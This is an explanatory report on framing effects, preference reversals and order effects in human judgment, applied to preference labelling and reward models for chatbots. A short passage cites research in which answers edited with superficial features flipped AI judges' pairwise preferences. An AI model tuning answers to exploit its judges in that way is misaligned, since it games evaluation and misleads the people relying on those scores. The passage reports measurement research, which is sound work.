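Even real pairs aren't enough for some training methods. Inclusive learning, which aims to produce each type of answer as often as people prefer it, uses the language model's probability of an answer as that answer's score. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one idea to another. Each phrasing of the popular idea should then end up 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the other. If the model can phrase each idea in 10 ways, it expresses the popular one 60 percent of the time, as intended. But if it can phrase the less popular idea in 100 ways, it expresses the popular one only 13 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to write them.

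## How wording changes risky and social choices

A choice can also change when only the description of the options changes. This is called a framing effect, and it violates description invariance. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between programs A and B, and another group of 155 chose between C and D.

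| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A: 200 people will be saved | B: a 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved and a 2/3 chance that nobody will be | 72 |
| Deaths | C: 400 people will die | D: a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that 600 people will | 22 |

With 600 people at risk, A is the same program as C, and B is the same as D. No student saw both wordings, so none contradicted herself. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen different programs under the two wordings. Even if everyone who would accept the sure deaths in C would also accept the sure rescue in A, they would make up only 22 of the 72 percent who chose A. The other 50 percent would have switched to D.

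### The prospect-theory explanation

According to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. People who read "200 people will be saved" tend to count from 600 deaths and see a gain, while people who read "400 people will die" tend to count from none and see a loss. Differences also matter less to people the further they are from the reference point, so going from a $10 gain to a $20 gain feels like more than going from $110 to $120.

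Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the value function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Suppose this function applies to lives as well as money, and outcomes are weighted by their actual probabilities. Saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. A one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 600^0.88, or about 93, so we would expect people to take the sure option. When the options are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths are worth about −439 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth about −418, so we would expect people to gamble.

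Both preferences here come entirely from the exponent. If it were 1, the sure option and the gamble would tie in both wordings. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than equal gains, but it multiplies both C and D, so it can't affect the choice between them. Tversky and Kahneman also thought that people give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should, which would strengthen both preferences.

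The same attitudes to gains and losses can lead people to choose something plainly worse. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected together give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When another 86 students saw the combined options, all chose the better one.

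Describing a gamble in stages can also change people's choices, even when money is at stake. In one game, players had a 25 percent chance of reaching a second stage, where they could have either $30 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74 percent chose the $30. Tversky and Kahneman offered other students the same gambles without the stages, as a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $45, and only 42 percent chose the $30. The researchers had randomly picked one participant in ten to play for real money.

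### The replication record

Researchers usually report the size of a framing effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means in standard deviations. Kühberger translates a d of 0.60 into a rise from 36 to 64 percent in the share of people choosing an option. The last column of the table below shows the other results converted in roughly the same way.

| Evidence | Effect size | Approximate gap (percentage points) |
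|---|---|---|
| Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, about 30,000 people | d = 0.31 | 15 |
| His 2018 update with Steiger, corrected for publication bias | d = 0.52 | 25 |
| Many Labs, 36 samples, 2014 | d = 0.60 | 28 |
| Survey in 49 countries, over 100,000 people, 2022 | h = 0.61 (similar to d) | 30 |

The two meta-analyses covered many kinds of framing task, while the other two results come from the disease problem. The Many Labs result is especially trustworthy because Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, fixed the procedure in advance and included every sample regardless of its result. They dropped the word "Asian" from the problem and named each sample's own country. The effect is therefore real, but a little over half the size of the original 50-point gap.

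DeKay and colleagues (2022) tested the framing effect while varying whether lives, money, animals or crops were at risk, along with the amounts, probabilities, order of the options and layout. According to Kühberger, the effect held up across almost all of these variations and averaged about 26 points. The evidence is less uniform with real money. In a 2002 experiment by Kühberger and colleagues, people showed the usual pattern when payoffs were larger but gambled under both wordings when payoffs were small.

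FORRT's online atlas of replications lists four replications connected with the 1981 paper *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, all successful. One concerns a different problem, in which shoppers can save a fixed amount by travelling to another branch. Of 7,228 people, 49 percent would go to save on a cheap item, but only 32 percent would go to save on an expensive one.

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put the money gambles from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They reproduced 12 of the 13 contrasts between questions, though some effects were smaller. This is good evidence for the pattern of choices that prospect theory was designed to describe, but it doesn't establish that the value function makes people reverse their choices in the disease problem.

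### Other explanations of the disease problem

The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". On this reading, more than 200 people might be saved under program A and more than 400 might die under program C, so choosing A but rejecting C would be sensible. Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58 percent chose the sure rescue and 26 percent the sure deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 percent.

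That halves the gap, but Mandel had only about 38 people in each condition, and the reduction wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.293). Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect even with the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn gives his students the problem each year with "exactly" included. Over two years, 63 percent chose the sure option when it was described as lives saved, compared with 25 percent when it was described as deaths.

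Mandel published a reply. In another experiment, he had asked people to choose and then to say how they had understood the numbers. The framing effect appeared only among those who had read them as "at least". But people may have reported whichever reading justified the choice they had just made. Some people probably do read the numbers as "at least", but this can't be the main cause of the effect if the effect remains strong when the wording rules out that reading.

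Other experiments are harder for prospect theory to explain. The gamble's description covers everyone at risk, but the sure option mentions only the 200 who live or the 400 who die. Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappears when researchers complete the sure option by adding that 400 people will not be saved. It also disappears when they leave the sure option unchanged but delete the part of the gamble about nobody being saved. In prospect theory, saving nobody has a value of zero, so deleting that part should make no difference.

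Fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd proposed in 1991, can explain this. In this theory, people reduce the numbers to a simple gist. They choose the sure rescue because "some people are saved" is better than "some are saved or none are", but they gamble when the options describe deaths because "some people die" is worse than "some die or none do". When researchers delete the clause about nobody being saved, both options have the gist "some people are saved", so people have no reason to prefer either.

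Prospect theory's 1992 version also predicts that the framing effect reverses at low probabilities, but a 1999 meta-analysis found no reversal. Other researchers argue that a speaker's choice of words gives listeners information about the options. Huizenga and colleagues (2023) compared formal versions of four explanations and found that a hybrid best fitted most people's choices. Prospect theory is still convenient for predicting which way a rewording will push people, but it probably doesn't fully explain why.

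### Rewording a description or an appeal

In 1998 Irwin Levin, Sandra Schneider and Gary Gaeth divided framing into three types. The disease problem is an example of the first, risky-choice framing. Attribute framing describes one feature of a single item positively or negatively, as when a shop labels beef "80 percent lean" or "20 percent fat". Goal framing stresses either the benefits of doing something or the harms of not doing it. A leaflet might say that people who go for cancer screening are more likely to catch a tumour early, or that people who don't go are less likely to.

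Prospect theory's account of attitudes to risk can't explain attribute framing, which involves no gamble. The usual explanation is that positive words bring positive associations to mind. In a meta-analysis of 25 food studies, which Kühberger cites, positive wording raised people's attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations but their intentions by only 0.05. Other research suggests that the effect shrinks or vanishes once people have tried the product. Most annotators only read about an item before rating it, so they are more exposed to this effect than people who go on to use it.

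Meta-analyses disagree about how strongly goal framing affects people. In *A meta-analytic review of framing effect*, Piñon and Gambara analysed 51 studies published between 1997 and 2003 and estimated effects of 0.44 for risky-choice framing, 0.26 for attribute framing and 0.44 for goal framing. Later meta-analyses put the effect of goal framing on persuasion at about 0.10 or found mixed results. Kühberger considers the evidence for goal framing weak at best, and a designer would be unwise to rely on the earlier estimate of 0.44.

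Answers to questions about what to permit can also depend on wording. In an experiment that Rugg published in 1941, 62 percent of Americans said the United States should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 percent said it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found an even larger effect when they repeated the experiment. The same difference could easily arise when people label chatbot answers, depending on whether the guidelines use the word "allow" or "forbid".

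### The name of the game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had American students play several rounds of such a game, calling it the Wall Street Game for some and the Community Game for others. In the first round, roughly a third of players cooperated in the Wall Street Game and roughly two-thirds in the Community Game. The researchers also found that the name affected cooperation among Israeli pilots. People who knew the players couldn't predict who would cooperate, and they greatly underestimated how much the name would matter.

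The name "Community Game" might make people want to cooperate, or it might make them expect the other player to. That expectation alone would be enough to get cooperation from someone who is happy to cooperate but doesn't want to be exploited.

Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2013), in *Do people care about social context?*, used the dictator game to separate these explanations. In this game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. The divider doesn't need to guess what the other person will do, so a label can affect her choice only by changing what she wants. In three large experiments, social labels made no difference. Labels do matter in the ultimatum game, where the other person can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Ellingsen and other colleagues found in 2012 that the prisoner's dilemma's name stopped affecting choices when the players moved in turn.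 These results suggest that labels mainly change what people expect of others.

Wording can still matter in a dictator game. *Mine, Ours or Yours?*, a working paper on a classroom experiment, compares three sets of standard instructions. Dividers gave away an average of 52 percent when the instructions led them to see the task as sharing out a sum, but 35 percent when they saw it as a test of generosity. These instructions did more than relabel the task, because they changed whose money it seemed to be. An annotator doesn't have to predict an opponent's behaviour, so renaming her task should matter little, but telling her whose interests to represent could matter much more.

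### How large an effect to expect

For questions on which people are fairly evenly divided, a designer could start from these estimates:

| Question | Likely effect of rewording |
|---|---|
| Sure outcome or gamble, in lives saved or deaths | 20 to 30 percentage points |
| Allow or forbid | 15 points or more |
| Rating an item by a positive or negative attribute | a quarter to half a standard deviation, sometimes more |
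| Appeal that stresses gains or losses | about a tenth of a standard deviation |
| Cooperation under different names for a game | around 30 points if players must guess what others will do, near zero if not |

These estimates apply only loosely to chatbot answers, because an annotator comparing two answers is rarely choosing between a certainty and a gamble. The figures for attributes and for allowing or forbidding are probably better guides. Reworded prompts have also received different harm ratings, and answers to moral dilemmas can depend on wording. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* cites evidence that framing effects in risky choices change when the question gives the percentage of lives saved instead of the number.

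An effect of this size can reverse what a reward model learns. If 64 percent of annotators choose A over B under one wording and 36 percent do under another, the Bradley-Terry model will put A ahead by about 0.58 under the first wording and behind by the same amount under the second. Collecting more labels under the same wording will only make the model fit the choices people make under that wording more closely. Screening annotators is also unlikely to help, because researchers have found no consistent link between thinking style and susceptibility to framing. Giving annotators more time might help, since the effect tends to be larger under time pressure and smaller when people have to deliberate.

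A developer can measure the effect of wording by giving each version to a different random group. If opinion is split almost evenly and each person answers once, about 50 people per version would usually be enough to detect a 28-point gap, about 150 to detect a 16-point gap, and nearly 1,600 to detect a 5-point gap.

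## Choosing, rating and pricing give different answers

People can choose A over B but give B the higher price or rating, even when the options and their descriptions stay the same. This is called a preference reversal. It violates procedure invariance, the principle that people should rank options the same way whether they are asked for a choice, a price or a rating.

### The likely bet and the long shot

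In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) built pairs of bets to produce preference reversals. In one pair, the likely bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Each bet was worth about $3.95 on average.

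In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a likely bet and a long shot in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the likely bet about half the time, but when they did, they usually put a higher price on the long shot. 127 students did this every time they chose the likely bet. The second experiment asked for buying prices, and the third used real money.

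| Experiment | People | Chose the likely bet, then priced the long shot higher (percent) | Chose the long shot, then priced the likely bet higher (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary | 173 | 83 | 6 |
| Buying prices, imaginary | 66 | 51 | 27 |
| Selling prices, real money | 14 | 56 | 11 |

Each percentage is a share of the occasions on which people chose that bet.

Mistakes in reporting a single ranking can't explain these figures. Suppose that students truly prefer the likely bet with probability p, and that both tasks reveal this preference except when students make mistakes, however often that happens. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated the p needed to produce the observed combinations of choices and prices. In the first experiment, p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.29, but it can never exceed 0.25. The other two experiments also gave impossible values. The students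 weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

In the real-money experiment, the researchers tried to get students to answer carefully. Each student chose from every pair three times and was reminded of their earlier answers before the last choice. To encourage students to state their true prices, the experimenter drew a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for the amount of the offer. Otherwise, the student played the bet. Naming too high a price couldn't raise the offer, but it could make the student miss one worth taking.

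Six of the 14 students still reversed whenever they chose the likely bet, and five did so sometimes. The researchers then interviewed those 11 and urged them to resolve the contradiction. Six soon changed an answer, and three changed only after the experimenter showed them how a trader could exploit them. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview, a student had chosen the likely bet all three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. If he traded at those prices, he would buy the long shot for 550, swap it for the likely bet and sell that for 400, losing 150 points.

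In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, including with bets that lost money on average.

Economists suspected that poor experimental controls caused preference reversals. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, expected better incentives and stricter procedures to eliminate reversals, or at least reduce them. Among people who chose the bet more likely to win, the reversal rate was 56 percent without incentives and 70 percent with them. Economists have since disputed whether incentives made reversals more common, but incentives didn't eliminate them. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, later had more success reducing reversals through repeated trading in markets.

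### Cyclic choices or bad prices

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting down too little, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point. Someone who starts from the long shot's $16 and halves it still prices the bet at about twice its average value. With the likely bet she starts from $4, so she can't overprice it by much.

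The second experiment supports this account. People priced the long shot above the other bet more often when its prize was larger relative to the other bet's (a correlation of 0.55 across 49 pairs), but this ratio did not affect which bet they chose. The difference between the two bets' possible losses strongly predicted choices but had no effect on prices.

Another possible explanation is that a person's choices run in a cycle, as regret theory allows. If she prefers the long shot to $4, $4 to the likely bet, and the likely bet to the long shot, her prices will be accurate but still contradict her choice. Or she might be unsure what either bet is worth. She could then price the long shot at almost anything up to $16 without being obviously wrong, but the likely bet at no more than $4.

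In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished intransitive choices from mispriced bets by adding a sure sum of money as a third option. Suppose someone chooses the likely bet over the long shot but prices the likely bet at $3 and the long shot at $6. She then chooses between each bet and $4.50 in cash.

| Her choices | Diagnosis | Share of reversals (percent) |
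|---|---|---|
| Long shot over cash, cash over likely bet | Her choices form a cycle | 10 |
| Cash over both bets | She overpriced the long shot | 66 |
| Both bets over cash | She underpriced the likely bet | 6 |
| Likely bet over cash, cash over long shot | She did both | 18 |

On these figures, nine in ten reversals come from people setting prices that don't match their own choices, mostly by pricing the long shot too high.

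In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) raise two doubts about the test. First, people's payments depended only on which bet they priced higher, so they had no reason to state exact prices. Second, an experimenter who fixes the sure sum in advance can miss a cycle. If someone's choices cycle only for sums between £6 and £7, offering £8 will not reveal it.

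They therefore inferred values from many choices. In their first experiment, 101 people chose between a 30 percent chance of £40 and nine sums from £4 to £12, four times each, and did the same for a 70 percent chance of £15. The more often someone chose a bet over cash, the higher its inferred value. Only 10 people had inferred values that contradicted their usual choice between the two bets. But when the same people stated values directly, they showed strong reversals of the usual kind. Loomes and Pogrebna found that stated values were too high for all the bets, not just the long shots.

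So most people who make a preference reversal don't have cyclic preferences between bets and money. Collins and James (2015) argue that a full explanation must include random variation in choices as well as the effect of the response method.

### The most important attribute

Choices can be distorted too. In *Contingent weighting in judgment and choice*, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two road-safety programs for a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. One program would reduce deaths to 500 for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between them, 67 percent took the program that saved more lives.

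In a task called matching, other people saw the same programs with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who filled in $40 million for the safer program must prefer the cheaper program when the safer one costs $55 million. Only 4 percent gave figures implying that they preferred the safer program.

The safer program saves 70 more lives for $43 million more, or about $614,000 per life. Most people who chose between the programs were willing to pay that, but hardly anyone who did the matching task was. The researchers used the term "prominence effect" for the tendency of the most important attribute to weigh more in choice than in matching. One explanation is that "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give for a choice, while matching requires people to trade lives against money explicitly. It isn't obvious whether choice or matching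 gives the mistaken answer.

### Seeing options together or alone

Preferences can reverse even when people give a price both times. Christopher Hsee (1996), in *The evaluability hypothesis*, asked students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. Some priced two dictionaries side by side, and others saw and priced only one.

| Dictionary | Price when seen together | Price when seen alone |
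|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $19 | $24 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $27 | $20 |

Hsee's explanation is that few people can tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary without a second dictionary to compare it with, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

Someone who rates chatbot answers one at a time has the same difficulty. She may easily notice clumsy formatting but miss an omission that a second answer would have revealed. Replacing comparisons with separate ratings therefore changes both the kind of judgment she makes and what she can see.

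### Ratings and rankings of chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and choices for answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo rated single answers from 1 to 7, and separately picked the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated answer was also the one chosen.

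| Percentage of pairs | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 41 | 42 |
| A tie in one format only | 45 | 49 |
| Opposite winners | 14 | 9 |

Most of the disagreements between the formats, which occur on about 60 percent of pairs, therefore involve ties. Equal scores are common on a seven-point scale when about 80 percent of answers score above 4. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 34 percent of cases for people and 38 percent for the model, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

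Much of the inconsistency between people's ratings and rankings may be ordinary disagreement between annotators. Bansal and colleagues also compared one annotator's rankings with the majority verdict of three others. These matched 62.7 percent of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Under the same scoring, the ratings and rankings in the table match 63 percent of the time, so they disagree about as much as different annotators' rankings do.

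The format still affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. Human evaluators compared the picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Gain in win rate over unselected Alpaca answers (percentage points) | Evaluators compared answers | Evaluators rated answers |
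|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Reward model trained on rankings | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The rankings-trained system led by almost 6 points when evaluators compared answers, but this lead disappeared when they rated answers instead. It then trailed by 0.7 points, too small a gap with 553 instructions to show that the other system was better.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found much closer agreement between ratings and comparisons. They added comparisons to the HelpSteer2 dataset. In the same task, each annotator saw both answers together, rated each one, and then said which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference. This design ruled out separate evaluation and a change of annotator as causes of disagreement between ratings and comparisons.

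Even so, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons capture finer distinctions than a five-point scale. Their conclusion is plausible, but their processing exaggerates consistency. Annotators couldn't mark a pair as tied, and when a pair had more than three labels, the researchers kept the three most similar. If five annotators guess which answer is slightly better, at least three must pick the same one, so the three labels kept will be unanimous.

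Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings and on comparisons of the same answers, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known winners. The best ratings-only model scored 93.0 and the best comparisons-only model 92.7. A model trained on ratings first and comparisons second scored 93.7. The differences are small and give no reason to drop either format.

Researchers have recently moved from counting disagreements between formats to testing what each format is good for. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tuhina Tripathi and colleagues edited answers to include features that AI judges like but that don't make an answer better. The edits flipped about 35 percent of the judges' pairwise preferences, but only 9 percent of verdicts based on scoring each answer separately. Side-by-side comparison may therefore be easier for a chatbot to exploit, at least when the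 judge is an AI model.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum (2025) argue that developers need to know whether correcting an error in one conversation matters more than improving the style in another, and that a choice between two answers doesn't reveal this. They collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better answers, and report that adding these to the training data improved results. The bet experiments are a reason for caution about such judgments, because people erred most when stating prices.

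### What to conclude when the formats disagree

Suppose annotators choose answer A over answer B but rate B higher. A developer might conclude that one of the formats is biased, keep the more reliable one, and correct or discard the other. For bets, the evidence suggests that prices are the biased format. People's choices mostly agree with one another, while their prices don't because people start from the prize when they set a price. But the test with a sure sum treats choices as the standard and counts any departure from them as a pricing error, so it can't detect a bias that affects all choices, as the prominence effect might.

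The other possible conclusion is that each format measures something different. A comparison measures which answer people favour when they see both, and a separate rating measures how good an answer seems alone. A shop that stocks only one of Hsee's dictionaries would do better to use the prices people gave when they saw each dictionary alone. Chatbot users usually see one answer at a time, so separate ratings may better predict whether they are satisfied, while comparisons may better show which answer would have served them best. On this view, an average of the two would measure neither, so a developer should fit a separate score for each format and decide which to train towards.

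A developer could adapt the sure-sum test to investigate why an annotator's choices and ratings disagree. Suppose she chooses A over B but rates A at 4 and B at 6. The developer finds a third answer, C, that she rated 5, and asks her to compare it with A and B. If she prefers A to C and C to B, her choices form a ranking that her ratings contradict. If she prefers B to C and C to A, her choices form a cycle.

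## Order effects in data labelling and moral judgment

An annotator's answer can depend on how the items and answers are ordered, even if the wording and response format stay the same. She may favour an answer because it appears first or on the left (a position effect). Her last judgment may make the next one more similar or more different (a sequence effect). Her standards may also drift over a session or a day as she tires, gains practice or changes mood. Order affects answers to moral dilemmas too, and philosophers disagree about whether this makes moral judgments unreliable.

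### Which answer appears first

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured the second of two answers in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent, with no overall winner in the rest. In the Bradley-Terry model, that gap corresponds to a score difference of about 0.13. Position may not be the cause, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The annotators' helpfulness ratings favoured the second answer by a similar margin, which could happen if the second answers were better or if position also affected the ratings.

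To isolate the effect of position, researchers have to show the same pair in both orders. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) did this with 1,000 novice judges of results for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They showed the judges two copies of a results page, one with the usual white background and one with a neon green background that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32 percent preferred it, compared with 21 percent when it was on the right. If the two groups were alike, position decided the answer for at least 11 percent of people.

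Experienced judges were much less affected by position. They compared about 5,000 pairs of result pages, five times in each arrangement, and placing a page on the left raised its share of preferences by only about 2 percent. The possible bias in HelpSteer2-Preference favours the second answer, so developers shouldn't assume that people always lean towards whatever comes first.

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an order bias of 20 percent for people and 32 percent for Vicuna, a small chatbot of the time. Each figure is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the same position both before and after the two answers were swapped. Someone flipping a coin would pick whichever answer came first both times on 25 percent of pairs, and whichever came last both times on another 25 percent. The human figure is below 25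 percent, so it doesn't show that people favour either position.

If a judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, a preference for one position shows up as a difference between how often it picks the first answer both times and how often it picks the last. GPT-4 picked the first answer both times on 17 percent of pairs and the last on 6 percent, so it leaned towards the first answer, even though both figures are below the 25 percent expected from coin flips. Koo and colleagues report only the larger of the two figures for people, so the same comparison can't be made for them.

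### What the annotator saw before

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested whether one label affects the next. They fitted this equation to several existing datasets:

current label = a + b × (previous label) + c × (expert label)

The expert label represents the label the item should get. If annotators judged each item on its merits, b would be zero. For yes-or-no tasks, the researchers used the logistic version of the equation.

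In one such task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in a second they decided which of two events happened first. Among workers who were right at least 60 percent of the time, b was −0.17 in the first task and −0.57 in the second. If a worker had a 50 percent chance of answering "yes" after a "no", her chance of answering "yes" after a "yes" would be about 46 percent in the first task and 36 percent in the second. She may expect the answers to alternate, as a gambler expects red after a run of black, or an item that is clearly a "yes" may make the next one look weaker by comparison.

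When workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, each score tended to move towards the one before it. The effect was small for reliable workers (b = 0.03) and larger for workers whose scores the organisers had rejected (b = 0.19). Among reliable workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch of 100 sentences to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were still working out how to use the scale at the start.

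Collecting more ratings didn't remove the order effect, because everyone who rated a batch saw it in the same order. Translations that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poorly rated one. When Mathur and colleagues averaged the scores of 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12. Unlike the equation, this comparison doesn't adjust for the quality of the translation being rated, so part of the gap may exist because better translations happened to follow highly rated ones.

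Thomas and colleagues found that a judge's first label in a session influenced her later ones, though the effect faded after about ten labels. When the first label was "perfect", later labels were 47 percent more likely than usual to be "perfect" too. The corresponding increase for "bad" was 9 percent. Judges also scored a page about half a point higher, out of 100, for each earlier time they had seen its website.

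Since sequence effects run in opposite directions in different tasks, no standard correction will remove them.

### Fatigue and the time of day

The Bing judges also scored pages differently at different hours. Their scores were 3.8 points below the overall average at the harshest time, in the middle of the night, and 2.7 points above it at the most generous time. The pattern remained after Thomas and colleagues allowed for differences between judges. Two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so a company that had one scored before dawn and the other at lunchtime could easily choose the worse one.

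As a session went on, scores rose by about one point an hour and varied less, and judges spent less time on each one. Thomas and colleagues suspect that a tired judge finds it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check it. Microsoft had trained these judges, paid them by the hour and audited their work, so the drift could be larger in a less careful operation.

Sometimes many judges' labels shift at the same time. In April 2021, one of Bing's quality measures fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight, though it usually varied by only about 0.1 a day. A major religious festival had just begun, and the largest changes were mostly in countries where many people observe it. When Microsoft collected new labels, the scores returned to normal. The researchers think the judges may have been tired or hungry, but they can't confirm it.

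In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) tested whether annotators' judgments of offensive language change as they work through a batch of tweets. They randomly divided 3,000 tweets into batches of 50, and up to 15 annotators labelled each batch. Annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Boredom or fatigue could explain the decline.

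The evidence is weaker than it looks, however. Every annotator of a batch saw the tweets in the same order, so each tweet had only one position. If milder tweets happened to fall late in the batches, they would produce the same decline. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of randomisation could be responsible for the decline, and that they can't identify the cause. The significance test also treats the 44,550 labels as independent, although labels for the same tweet tend to agree.

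### What random order removes

Random order turns some of these biases into noise, but it doesn't remove them from individual labels.

| Effect | What random order does | What stays in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Each answer gains from its position as often as it loses | Noise in single labels |
| Sequence | Each item follows good and bad items equally often, if every annotator has her own order | Noise in single labels |
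| Drift | Every item gets the same mix of fresh and tired judgments | A shift in the overall level, and any change in what people prefer when tired |

Suppose annotators choose A over B 65 percent of the time when A comes second and 55 percent when it comes first. If the developer shows each order equally often, the average is 60 percent. But if each pair gets only one label, position may have decided that label. A developer who records the order can add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

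P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B) + k)))

Here k is the bonus for A's position, positive when A is in the favoured place and negative otherwise. We can estimate the size of the bonus from the labels unless one model's answers always appear in the same place.

To reduce sequence effects, Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each worker the items in a separate random order. If all workers see the same random order, a translation that follows an excellent one gets the same advantage from every worker. This matters little for comparisons of whole translation systems, because each system's sentences follow good and bad ones about equally often. It matters more for a reward model, which learns from individual items.

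If all of an annotator's scores drift upward, her rankings can stay the same, but the number of tweets she calls hateful can still change, or her scores from one month can stop being comparable with those from another. Thomas and colleagues therefore advise releasing competing jobs at the same time and repeating some items in different batches.

Randomizing the order of items doesn't correct for tiredness if tiredness changes what people prefer. Suppose fresh annotators choose a long, careful answer over a short one 60 percent of the time, while tired annotators do so 45 percent of the time. If half the labels come from tired annotators, the overall rate will approach 52.5 percent, not 60 percent, as the developer collects more labels.

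In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply this reasoning to distress, proposing that annotators under sustained strain come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. If strained annotators supplied 20 percent of the labels, and strain raised their chance of choosing such an answer by 15 percentage points, the overall rate would rise by 3 percentage points. For an evenly matched pair, that would change the gap between the two answers' scores by about 0.12.

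These numbers are illustrative, and the paper reports no measurements of annotators or models. Its proposed pilot study would test whether software can reliably detect the predicted style in answers from three versions of an open model. Detecting the style wouldn't show whether distressed annotators caused it. To test that directly, researchers would need to know what each annotator had seen and how her choices changed afterwards, but this information is mostly proprietary.

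### Order and wording in moral dilemmas

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, Push, he can stop it only by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of switching but not of pushing. But people who have just judged Push tend to approve less of Switch, while judging Switch first has much less effect on their judgment of Push.

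*Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996) contains some of the earliest evidence that moral judgments are unstable. People agreed more readily with an option described as saving some people than with the same option described as killing others. Their approval of an action could also depend on which dilemmas they had judged before it.

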